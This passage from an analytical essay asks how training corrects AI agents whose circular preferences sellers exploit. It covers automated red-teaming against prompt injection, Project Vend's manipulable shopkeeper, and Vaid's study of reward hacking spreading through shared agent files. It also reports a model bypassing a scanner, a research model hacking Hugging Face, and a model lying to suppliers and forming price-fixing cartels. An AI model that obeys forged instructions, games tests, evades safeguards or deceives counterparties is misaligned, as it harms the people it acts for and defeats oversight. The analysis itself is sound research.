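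Kongsilp also tried a separate judge that read only the users' reactions. One version mistook polite farewells for approval, as when a user thanked the assistant for trying and left with nothing. Three of its five runs learned from between one and three of these failures on the first night, and their scores fell almost to zero by the next day. A stricter version waited for a clear verdict on the result. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 after two weeks but only 9 to 22 by day 60, even though at most 10 percent of their lessons were failures. The study doesn't establish why these scores fell.

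These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and in the store they mainly learned to complete a purchase at all, so their collapses may exaggerate the danger to larger systems. The final experiment more closely resembles the situation of a principal who can't see what an agent has done. The models handled airline and retail customer service, where success depended on records that the simulated customers couldn't see. The judge interpreted the customers' thanks correctly, but 80 percent of the conversations it accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate across all test tasks fell from 23 to 4 percent in 30 days.

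The larger model's overall success rate still fell to 13 percent with a judge that checked the records, even though every lesson was correct. Nearly three quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. It improved on those but got much worse at phone support, which it never practiced. A shopping agent that learned only from its successes could likewise get better at booking flights and worse at handling phone plans.

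## Preference data, adversarial training and new model generations

Few developers update a model's weights from live use every few hours, so a $3 loss will usually affect the shopping agent's training more slowly, if at all. The developer might train the agent on people's judgments of its answers, train it against a simulated attacker, or turn its failures into tests and training for the next model. These methods take weeks or months, and each brings only some kinds of exploitation into training.

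### Judgments of single responses

Preference data comes from users and paid raters, who rate answers or choose between two of them. In its account of the 2025 sycophancy problem, OpenAI said that each major update to GPT-4o involved new post-training. The reward signals include whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, as well as whether users like it.

Developers commonly turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that after a conversation x, the chance that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

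P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

where r is the score that the reward model learns. Suppose 80 percent of raters favor accepting each phone offer when they see it on its own. The reward model will then score acceptance about 1.4 points above refusal at all three offers. The $3 loss appears in none of these comparisons.

Giving raters the earlier messages helps only partly. At the third offer, a careful rater would notice that accepting puts the customer back on plan A, and might prefer a refusal. But the agent has already paid $2 by then, and the first offer still looks fine. If training corrected only the third answer, the customer would end up on plan B and $2 poorer.

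One of OpenAI's methods for predicting failures before release has a similar limit. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the company takes real conversations, keeps the earlier messages and has the unreleased model rewrite only the next response. Researchers count how often a problem appears, then check the estimate against real traffic after release. The situations are realistic, but replaying the third phone offer would show only what the new model does after the old one has accepted two swaps.

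OpenAI also has reasoning models examine real interactions for signs that the model failed to help, including reactions from users who don't realize that anything went wrong. This could detect a failure when a puzzled customer asks why they are still on plan A, but not when the customer never returns to the conversation.

Preference data works better for faults that are visible in a single response. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that GPT-5.3 Instant, released on March 3, 2026, "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. Thirteen days later, OpenAI updated the model again to cut teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". A rater can spot that habit in one answer, and millions of users see it.

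### Whose conversations developers may train on

A developer also needs permission to train on a conversation, and the rules differ between consumers and businesses. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on individuals' use of ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex unless they opt out. If a user who has opted out rates a response, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. The March 2026 version of the policy also listed Operator, an agent that used a browser on people's behalf, among the services for individuals.

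Anthropic has asked its consumer users to choose since 2025. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company keeps new conversations for up to five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. The data can include what its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, collects, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*

Business and API traffic is off limits for training by default at both OpenAI and Anthropic. (An API lets a firm build its own product on a developer's model.) ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, quotes a clause in Anthropic's commercial contract saying that Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services." Customers can volunteer their data, either by sharing feedback, evaluation data or API traffic with OpenAI or by joining Anthropic's Development Partner Program. Anthropic may also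 train on business conversations that someone rates, though the owner of a team or enterprise account can switch the rating buttons off. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), Google didn't use paying customers' prompts or responses to improve its products, but it did use those of non-paying users, and human reviewers could read them.

These defaults matter because agents that trade for firms would mostly run on business accounts. When a customer flatters a phone company's sales agent into a $5 discount, the conversation takes place on the company's account, so the model's developer normally can't train on it, even if the customer allows training in their own ChatGPT settings. The phone company could fine-tune a copy of the model on its own records, but that would correct only that copy.

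The firm may still benefit from other people's losses, because developers often offer the same models to consumers and businesses. A correction that began with a shopper's complaint can therefore reach a purchasing department. Corrections pass from businesses to consumers much less often. If some exploits work only on firms' agents, for instance because they depend on bulk contracts, consumers' conversations won't reveal them.

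Records that the developer may use can also lack the part that shows the loss. Anthropic's consumer training data and feedback records leave out raw content from connected tools, such as a customer's files, unless someone copies it into the conversation, so a phone bill that the agent looked up could be missing. Anthropic also removes the user's identity from feedback before using it and doesn't combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. If the three swaps happened in three conversations a week apart, Anthropic would receive a thumbs-down on the last one without the first two. These privacy protections are sensible, but they make a circle of swaps hard to reconstruct.

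Asking the principal to approve every purchase doesn't solve this. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its assistant buy things for a user. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes, explains that the user reviews the merchant, items and total before authorizing the payment. This review would stop many bad purchases. But a customer who sometimes favors coverage and sometimes price might approve all three $1 switches, and the developer would then have three records of a satisfied principal.

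### Training against an attacker

A developer that builds its own exploiter doesn't need customers' records. OpenAI has done this for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. The losses prompt injection causes usually don't come from inconsistent preferences, but OpenAI's work is still the best-documented case of exploitation, or the threat of it, leading a developer to retrain an agent.

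ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that OpenAI launched in October 2025, has an agent that reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published that December, describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. The attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before submitting a final version. It has an advantage over outsiders because they can't see the agent's private reasoning.

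OpenAI then trained new versions of the agent against its best attacker, focusing on the attacks that worked at the time, and released one of them to all Atlas users. It also used records of the attacks to improve monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context.

When OpenAI sees outsiders using a new tactic, it can also imitate the tactic in the loop and train against it. But the December update responded to a class of attacks that OpenAI had found itself, and the company says it aims to find such attacks before outsiders do. The update therefore shows a developer correcting an agent because it expects exploitation, without waiting for anyone to lose money.

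OpenAI has since expanded the method. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain that they wanted a trained attacker because attacks written by human testers, produced by prompting a model, or collected from real use are too few, and a model trained on them quickly overfits to their patterns. This is a serious problem for the idea that exploitation in use will supply the correction by itself. ChatGPT has far more users than most agents will ever have, and OpenAI still found real attacks too scarce to train on alone.

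OpenAI trained GPT-Red and a varied group of defending models against each other. For each round, the researchers chose an ordinary task, such as reading email or writing code, and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text. GPT-Red received a goal, such as getting the defender to leak private data, and could test draft attacks before submitting one. It earned a reward if the submitted attack was valid and succeeded. The defender earned a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. Reinforcement learning then updated both. OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning for one of its recent production models.

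In a test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which came out in July. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, where the attack comes in the user's own message, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. It failed on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections overall. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if attempts were independent, a thousand of them would have a 39 percent chance of at least one success.

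The policy gradient gives no weight to situations that never occur in training, and an attacker of this kind addresses that gap by producing them. Suppose the middle of the phone-plan circle occurs once in ten million ordinary episodes. An attacker that can produce it once in a thousand attempts makes it 10,000 times more common. The attacker will also concentrate on whichever attacks currently work.

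Whether this would correct circular preferences depends on what the attacker is rewarded for. Wallace and colleagues give example goals of leaking data, running untrusted code and taking destructive actions such as deleting a directory. In most of their training the attacker changes one piece of content, although some settings allow several turns. A money pump needs a series of offers, but none has to contain a malicious instruction, so a defender could resist every injection and still accept all three swaps.

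OpenAI did test GPT-Red on something close to a market. An AI agent made by Andon Labs ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing in a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. But it succeeded by misleading the agent about who was giving the instructions, so a consistent ranking of prices wouldn't have helped.

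Adapting the method to the phone plans looks feasible. The attacker would play the seller through a series of offers, and its reward would be the fees it collected. The agent's reward would be the value of its final plan to the principal, minus those fees. Someone would have to specify that value, including how much extra coverage is worth, so the developer would be training the agent toward a ranking of plans that the developer had largely chosen in advance.

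### Turning failures into tests for the next model

A developer can change much more than a few responses when it trains a new generation of a model. OpenAI, for example, has described how it used its own incidents. After a long-running model misbehaved while employees were using it, the company paused internal use and built adversarial tests from the failures. Better performance on those tests led to safer behavior once the model was back in use. IT Brief New Zealand reports that in one failure the model deliberately bypassed a scanner, and that OpenAI also changed the model's training after finding that it retained instructions less reliably over long sessions.

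OpenAI concluded that for long tasks a developer has to ask "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" as well as whether each action is allowed. That question is needed for the phone-plan circle because every swap is allowed. A test built from the incident could start the agent on plan A, let a simulated seller make all three offers, and check which plan the agent holds and what it has spent. Of the slower routes, this one is best suited to a loss that is visible only across the whole series.

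It also depends most on people noticing the failure. The scanner bypass was easy to notice because it was alarming and the model had openly written about what it was doing. A few dollars in switching fees would probably get less attention than that, or than the internal research model that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reports that GPT-6 includes additional safeguards because of the hack. OpenAI had announced in August that it would reassess how it develops frontier models, and it released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so a severe enough failure can affect a release within weeks. But the failure may not have changed the model's training, since safeguards can sit outside the weights and a month leaves little time to train.

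New models may also learn about old failures from published accounts, because pretraining text includes news stories, papers and blog posts about AI systems. Developers don't fully control what that text contains. MindStudio's *Are AI Labs Losing Control of Model Training?*, a software vendor's blog post, says that material related to misalignment sat undetected in Anthropic's pretraining data for about 18 months. Training on accounts of a money pump could help a model recognize one, but it could also teach the model to expect the agent to accept the third swap. Published accounts are therefore a much less dependable correction than a test built for the purpose.

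### Delays and what they cost

The delays below come from developers' own accounts and release dates. They measure how often each route produces a new version, which is easier to establish than the time from a particular loss to its correction.

| Route | Signal it carries | Typical delay | Would a loss over several swaps show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live reinforcement learning | Users' reactions, and outcomes such as whether they keep the code | About five hours at Cursor | Only if the reward covers the whole series and the loss appears quickly |
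| Preference data | Ratings and comparisons of responses | About two to ten weeks between updates at OpenAI | Rarely, because people mostly judge one response at a time |
| Adversarial training | Attacks that make the agent fail, mostly from a simulated attacker | About two months from the launch of Atlas to its retrained agent; later, with each new model | Yes, if the attacker earns rewards for the total it takes |
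| New model generation | Tests and training changes based on known failures, and published accounts | 56 to 75 days between recent OpenAI flagships, plus preparation | Yes, if someone notices the loss and tests the whole series |

For preference data, the interval between updates ranges from the 13 days between the two GPT-5.3 Instant updates to the slower pace of GPT-4o, which had five major updates in its first year. Some small updates don't change the weights. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.2 Instant's personality by rewriting its system prompt.

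OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, 2026. LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* dates the release of GPT-6 Astra to September 3, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* dates GPT-6.2 Astra to November 17. The gaps are 56 and 75 days, so 70 days is a reasonable round figure for the time between new generations at a fast-moving developer.

Suppose a seller takes the shopping agent around its circle once an hour, at $3 a time. If a correction arrives after five hours, the agent has lost $15. If it arrives after 70 days, the loss is

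$3 × 24 × 70 = $5,040

or 336 times as much. A seller who did this to 1,000 customers at once would collect just over $5 million before the new model came out.

Even this assumes that the loss happens at a convenient time. A developer has to stop adding new data some time before release so that it can train and test the model. If training and testing take 30 days and releases come every 70, a loss reported just before the cutoff is corrected 30 days later, and one reported just after it is corrected 100 days later. The seller would take $2,160 in the first case and $7,200 in the second.

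The corrected model may then take longer to reach the people who need it. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026, it kept the model available through the API. A firm that has tested its purchasing agent on one model has good reason not to switch at once, but each week on a model with the circle costs it another $504. Within ChatGPT, too, an update may reach only some users. On October 29, OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering for people on the free and cheapest plans but did not change the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers.

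Exploiters can change tactics before a correction arrives. Suppose the seller changes its script every two weeks and earns $1,008 from each. By day 70, when a new model arrives, the seller has finished with five scripts. If the model has learned to refuse only the first, which the seller dropped 56 days earlier, it saves the customer nothing. Had the same narrow correction arrived within five hours, it would have cut that script's earnings to $15. A slow correction has to cover offers that nobody has made yet, so its value depends on how far the training generalizes.

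OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, behaved like this seller. Each time the defenders learned to resist a strategy during training, GPT-Red succeeded less often and moved on to another. Attackers outside OpenAI also adapt. In August 2026, more than seven months after OpenAI announced the retrained browser agent, Antipov reported on the Russian site SecurityLab that a new attack had got past the defenses of Atlas and other AI browsers (*Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?*, 2026).

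A new model generation can disrupt exploiters by accident. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models and found that an attack on one often failed against the others. A seller's phone-plan script might likewise stop working on the next model, even if nobody had reported it. But the new model could have a different circle, and the seller can search for one as soon as the model is on sale, while the developer is still working from records of the old circle.

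## Fixes that leave the weights alone

A new model generation may take 70 days to arrive, but the company running the shopping agent can change the agent's instructions the same afternoon. It might add a line that forbids paying to switch phone plans more than once a month. The agent would still pay $1 to move from plan A to plan C, but it would refuse the next two swaps that month. The circular preference would remain in its weights, so a seller could still get it to make all three swaps, one each month.

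### What an operator can change

An operator, the company that puts a model into a product, can change more than the model's instructions. It could require the agent, before paying any fee, to compare the plan it would end up with to the one it started with. It could also supply a tool that shows the fees paid so far, or have a second program screen sellers' offers.

It could also limit spending, though the result depends on whether the limit applies to each purchase or to the total. An AI-run vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom could make single purchases of up to $80 on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. An $80 limit on each purchase would never stop a $1 fee. A $2 limit on total switching fees would stop the third swap, leaving the customer on plan B after paying $2 in fees.

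Andon Labs, the company behind that machine, had seven AI-run vending machines in offices by August 2025, and people tried to trick most of them every day. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that instructions often failed to protect the agents. They gave discounts even after the company had explicitly told them not to. One agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Reminding an agent of its profit goal helped.

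Human approval did better when someone created a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person had to complete every purchase. To save money, the company had its automatic monitors read short, overlapping stretches of messages, so they often couldn't determine whether an agent's statements were true. A monitor like this would also have trouble detecting phone swaps a week apart, although Andon Labs periodically had another model review longer stretches of the history.

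### A shop that gave away its stock

In the best-known test of such fixes, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (*Project Vend*, June 2025). The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. They named the agent Claudius and told it to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers, kept notes and talked to customers on Slack.

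The customers were Anthropic employees, and they immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items, but employees talked it into issuing many discount codes. It let other customers use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted, and it gave away items from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It also lost money without being tricked, because it priced metal cubes without checking what they cost and sold them for less than it had paid.

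Most of these losses don't clearly come from inconsistent preferences, since Claudius may not have known its costs or may have valued pleasing customers above profit. The discounts come closer to showing inconsistency. An employee asked why the shop offered a 25 percent employee discount when nearly all its customers were employees. Claudius agreed this was a problem and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It had chosen a different pricing policy when asked about policies than when asked for a discount. It may also have forgotten its plan, since Anthropic reported that learning and memory were substantial challenges.

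### Fewer discounts, more refunds

In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase, in which it replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 but didn't train a model for shopkeeping or add new defenses against manipulation. Most of the other changes were to the agent's surroundings. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, track customers and orders, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Revised instructions required it to research the price and delivery time of a new product before making an offer. Anthropic counted this requirement among its most effective changes.

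The company also gave Claudius a supervisor, an agent called Seymour Cash that set sales targets and decided on requests for lenient treatment of customers. After Seymour arrived, Claudius gave about 80 percent fewer discounts and half as many free items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both meant giving up the revenue entirely. Seymour turned down more than a hundred requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many.

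The same weakness seems to have moved from prices to refunds. Seymour had told Claudius not to set prices below a 50 percent margin, and a refund doesn't break that rule. The supervisor was also a poor independent check because it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Andon Labs' founders discuss how groups of agents can drift back into behaving like helpful assistants.

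The figures don't show whether the shop gave up less money overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it had been giving 100 discounts of $2 and 20 refunds of $10, for a total of $400. If discounts then fell by 80 percent and refunds tripled, the total would rise to $640. Sales may also have grown, which would explain some of the extra refunds, and some refunds may have been deserved.

The shop's finances did improve, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. It's hard to say why, because Anthropic changed the model, tools, instructions and supervision without a clear break between phases, and it also opened more locations. The newer models had different weights, so some of the improvement may have come from general training unrelated to the shop. Anthropic suggested that the business might have made money despite its supervisor.

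The customers, who were employees, also grew tired of asking for discounts, largely because they "moved on to other tricks." One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price. One persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the supervisor, and Claudius ended up announcing that an employee named Mihir was the company's actual chief executive. Fewer discounts therefore don't show that the agents had become harder to exploit in general.

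### Tests with other customers

Journalists tested the two setups again in late 2025, when the Wall Street Journal's newsroom hosted the machine for three weeks. Joanna Stern described the test in the Journal, and To Vima republished her account. The original setup, with Sonnet 3.7, firmly enforced its rules while only a few people could talk to it. After nearly 70 journalists joined the channel, one spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius to hold a giveaway, and another got it to stop charging altogether by citing a fake company rule. The business was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

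After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 with Seymour as supervisor. The agents refused price cuts for a while, even though the journalists had a week's practice by then. They gave in when one journalist produced forged board documents suspending Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. The agents were mistaken about whose orders to follow, as agents can be when a web page contains planted instructions. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the growing volume of messages and instructions might have made Claudius lose track of its goals.

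Later results are better, though they come mostly from Andon Labs itself. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported that Andon's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, said the machine in Anthropic's office did so well after six months that it became "a bit boring." About 25 Fortune journalists then tried to break a newer agent, Vendo. It rejected a request backed by a fake letter on hotel stationery, but it had trouble with dozens of simultaneous orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't.

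An operator can also switch to another company's model. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) described a Stockholm café whose agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted a customer's request for a 99 percent discount. Andon Labs replaced it with GPT-5.5, which was much harder to manipulate. The new model also refused to give anything free to an influencer who offered to promote the café to a claimed 17,000 followers, a deal Petersson thought might have been good. The café did better after the switch, but Gemini had run it during the unusual period after its opening, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

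### Whether a fix hides the fault from training

The masking argument is that fixes like these can leave a model's developer with less reason to correct the model itself and less evidence to work from. If a filter stops an exploit, the exploit disappears from later data, so training on that data never penalizes the disposition behind it. The disposition can then cause losses wherever someone uses the model without the filter.

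In the earlier invented example, a billion conversations produced 5,000 cases of exploitation and 50 signals for the developer. A filter that stopped 98 percent of the exploitation would leave 100 cases and, at the same rate of feedback, one signal. Customers protected by the filter would be much better off, but a company that bought the same model and ran it without a filter would be as exposed as before.

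Instructions mask a fault less completely, because they change the situation the model is in. Suppose a warning in the shopping agent's instructions cuts the rate at which it accepts bad swaps from 90 percent to 10 percent. The developer would still see some bad swaps and could train against them. But that training would directly reduce acceptance only when the warning was present, and any effect without it would be indirect.

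The evidence can survive an outside fix. Records from before the fix still exist, and a filter can log each attempt it blocks. In the example, that would give the developer 4,900 records, compared with the 50 signals it had from customers. But the operator would have to keep and share the records, and developers generally can't train on business traffic by default.

Andon Labs uses such records to copy a real deployment at a chosen moment, including the agent's accumulated history, and simulate what happens next. After a radio station run by Gemini agreed to play a song associated with Nazi marches, the company replayed the request 25 times with each of several models. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90 percent of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. A developer could replay a phone seller's offers in the same way, without the filter.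 Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a more general test, a simulated vending business that draws on real deployments and includes adversarial suppliers.

The developer can also train the model to behave without an instruction as it does with one, as Dong, Ye and colleagues did with lessons from simple games. If p is the instruction and s the situation, training reduces

D = Σₐ π(a | s, p) log [π(a | s, p) / π(a | s)]

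where the probabilities with the instruction serve as a fixed target. For the agent that accepts a swap 10 percent of the time with the warning and 90 percent without it, D is about 1.76. It reaches zero only when the agent also accepts 10 percent of the time without the warning. The method copies whatever the instruction actually produces, including its side effects. If Anthropic had used it on the second phase of Project Vend, the model might have learned to refuse discounts and hand out refunds.

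Masking doesn't make correction impossible, but someone still needs a reason to make it. Once customers stop losing money, the operator may see no reason to send old records to the developer, which has more pressing complaints to deal with. Anthropic suggested in its first report that reinforcement learning might eventually reward sound business decisions and discourage selling heavy metals at a loss. According to Petersson, the company later removed some training meant to develop business skills when it made Claude Opus 4.8, which implies that earlier models had received such training. Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' simulated vending business. Petersson doesn't link that training to the office shop, and its removal may not be the only reason for the lower score.

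Training for profit could also teach a model to exploit others. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 largely avoided the deceptive bargaining tactics of earlier models. Claude Fable 5 used them again, falsely telling a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. In other simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

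### Remembering a loss

Of the fixes that leave the weights alone, stored memory most resembles learning. After a loss, an agent can write a note and read it before the next deal, and the operator can pass the note on to the next model it installs. This counts as continual learning in the broad sense. Whether a note about one cheat also protects the agent from related cheats depends largely on what the agent writes down.

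Suppose the shopping agent discovers that it has paid $3 to get back its original phone plan. It might write itself a note: "Refuse this seller's offer of plan C." That would stop the seller's current script, but another seller could start with a different swap. The agent might write a more general note to compare its first and last plans and add up the fees before accepting a switch. This could also help with hotel rooms and subscriptions, if the agent found the note and recognized that it applied.

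The agent could also ask its principal to rank the plans, since it couldn't learn the ranking from the loss alone, and save the answer in a note. If the principal ranked A above B above C, an agent that followed the note would refuse the first swap. The weights would still contain the circular preferences, but the agent would act on a consistent ranking of these plans whenever it used the note.

Experience with the vending machines gives reasons for caution about relying on notes. Claudius could keep notes but still resumed discounts it had promised to end. Vendo's records included purchases it hadn't made. If an overloaded context contributed to the newsroom failure, adding a note after every trick could eventually make an agent easier to fool. A note kept by one customer's agent also protects only that customer. If a thousand customers' agents each have to be cheated once before they learn,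 the seller collects $3,000.

### What agents learn from a record of cheating

Sharing notes among agents would spread a lesson faster, but agents can also learn a trick from a note that describes it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, all running on models with fixed weights. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. They could submit correct code, report the faulty test, or cheat.

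When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared file that showed their teammates' code and whether each submission was accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file cheated too. In another, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when agents also saw a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. Vaid suggests that acceptance works as permission while the code shows how to cheat, so agents can still copy the method even if a rejection removes the permission.

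Warnings worked better if they came early. When the file didn't mark the cheat as accepted, 20 percent of agents cheated after one warning from an honest teammate in the team chat. After the cheat had been accepted, 82 percent cheated despite the same warning. In a test with no acceptance labels and a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

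These results apply only indirectly to the shopping agent's memory, because the agents in them were cheating a test and the shopping agent is being cheated by a seller. They still suggest that it should store a clear warning and leave out the full transcript of the seller's successful offers. An agent that read the transcript might treat three earlier acceptances as a reason to accept again, even if a later line marked them as mistakes.

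Vaid also tested whether the effect lasted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were given a new problem, with an empty file, in the same conversation. Of these agents, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Much of what the first agent had picked up was evidently missing from its notes or had little effect on the next agent. Bad habits may therefore not spread much through notes, but useful lessons may not either. The first agents weren't trying to record a lesson, though, and a note written as a warning might work better.

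The results vary a great deal between models. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. But nobody planted the cheat in a similar Google DeepMind experiment described in the newsletter Import AI (2026), where one agent found a way to fool an automatic grader and the method spread through the group's shared library. A library shared by every copy of the shopping agent could spread a warning about the phone plans, or a false note planted by the seller, just as fast.

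## What a penalty for being exploited teaches

Suppose the shopping agent's $3 loss does reach training, and the reward correctly counts the three swaps as a failure. Training then makes the agent less likely to repeat those swaps. But several quite different kinds of agent would avoid that loss, and most of them would still prefer plan A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Four ways to avoid the loss

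The narrowest result is an instance patch, in which the agent learns to refuse only offers that resemble this seller's script. Another seller can still exploit the agent by starting from plan B.

A class patch stops a family of exploits. The agent might learn, for example, never to pay a second switching fee soon after the first. It would then lose at most $1 in any quick circle of paid swaps, whether among phone plans or hotel rooms, but its preferences would still be circular.

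A wary agent refuses trades in general. It keeps plan A and all its money, but it also turns down a plan with the same coverage at half the price.

The inconsistency goes away only if the agent ranks the plans consistently, such as A above B above C. The seller then can't lead the agent through a circle of trades among those plans, and the agent can still accept an offer it ranks above what it has.

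A penalty based on fees barely distinguishes these agents. On the seller's original script, the wary agent, the agent that ranks A first and an agent with the right instance patch all pay nothing. The training data can even favor wariness. Suppose a good swap is worth $2 to the principal, an exploitative series costs $3, and the agent can't yet tell them apart. In a training set built from complaints, 90 percent of the conversations might be exploitative, so accepting everything would lose an average of $2.50 per conversation and refusing everything would be better. If only 5 percent of conversations in ordinary use are exploitative, accepting everything gains an average of $1.75, while refusing everything gains nothing. OpenAI's training against prompt injection allowed for this by also rewarding the agent for finishing the user's task.

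### A test that separates them

A developer can tell the four results apart with three groups of trials. The first has new exploits of the agent's circular preferences among phone plans, with different sellers, different starting plans and longer gaps between offers. The second has exploits of other inconsistencies, such as circular preferences among hotel rooms. The third has harmless trades that the principal would want the agent to accept.

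| What the agent learned | New exploits of the phone-plan circle | Exploits of other inconsistencies | Harmless trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance patch | Falls for most | Falls for them | Accepts |
| Class patch | Resists those of the same form | Resists those of the same form | Accepts most |
| Wariness | Resists | Resists those that need a trade | Refuses |
| Consistent ranking of the plans | Resists all | Falls for them, unless the ranking covers those goods too | Accepts |

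The new exploits should differ in form as well as wording. An agent that never pays a second fee would pass any test made up of quick paid swaps. It could still be exploited by the seller who announces a sequence of offers in advance, because that pump needs only one payment, the dollar the agent pays to keep plan A.

The developer should offer harmless trades in both directions. An agent that had learned to rank C above B above A would resist every phone-plan exploit but refuse a worthwhile upgrade from C to A, which could look like wariness. It would accept a swap from A to C, though, which a wary agent would refuse. The developer could also ask the agent to choose between each pair of plans with no seller and no fee. An agent that had only learned to distrust sellers would probably still choose in a circle.

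Passing a few trials is weak evidence that an agent can resist new exploits. An agent that still falls for 1 new exploit in 20 has a 36 percent chance of resisting 20 in a row, and its chance of passing every trial drops below 5 percent only when there are at least 59. The developer also has to keep the trials out of training, or an agent patched against enough individual exploits will pass them.

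### Safe from exploitation with incomplete preferences

An agent could do well on all three groups of trials and still not be coherent. For example, suppose an agent has no preference between plan A and a rail pass, and follows Thornley's rule against choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It might give up plan A for the pass, but it would then refuse to pay a dollar to swap back.

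These are sensible choices, and no seller can profit from them, so a penalty for losses would never apply to them. To find the gap, the developer would have to offer the agent a choice between plan A and the pass many times, then add a dollar to plan A and repeat the trials. An indifferent agent would now take plan A every time, while this agent would still sometimes take the pass.

The rule works only if the agent remembers what it turned down. If the seller makes the second offer in a new conversation a week later, an agent without stored notes won't know that it turned down plan A, and it might pay the dollar. Training could then penalize a real loss, but better memory would prevent that loss just as well as complete preferences would.

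In the debate over Wentworth and Lorell's pizza example, one participant objected that the rule fills the gaps in the agent's preferences anyway, because each refusal limits what the agent may choose later. Thornley agreed but replied that the preferences become complete only once the agent has faced a wide enough range of choices, which might take a very long time or never happen.

Thornley also described a case in which a penalty has no effect on a gap even though the agent doesn't look ahead. Applied to the phone plan, it runs as follows. Half the time, an agent that takes the rail pass will later get the chance to swap it for an improved plan A. The other half, an agent that takes plan A will later get the chance to swap it for an improved pass. If the agent takes plan A with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability

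0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

whatever p is, so training gains nothing by changing p. If the improved plan A is on offer 60 percent of the time and the improved pass 40 percent, the probability becomes 0.4 + 0.2p. This is lowest when the agent always takes the pass. The penalty now fills the gap, but the new preference reflects which offers are common and may have little to do with what the principal wants.

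### What case-by-case patching costs

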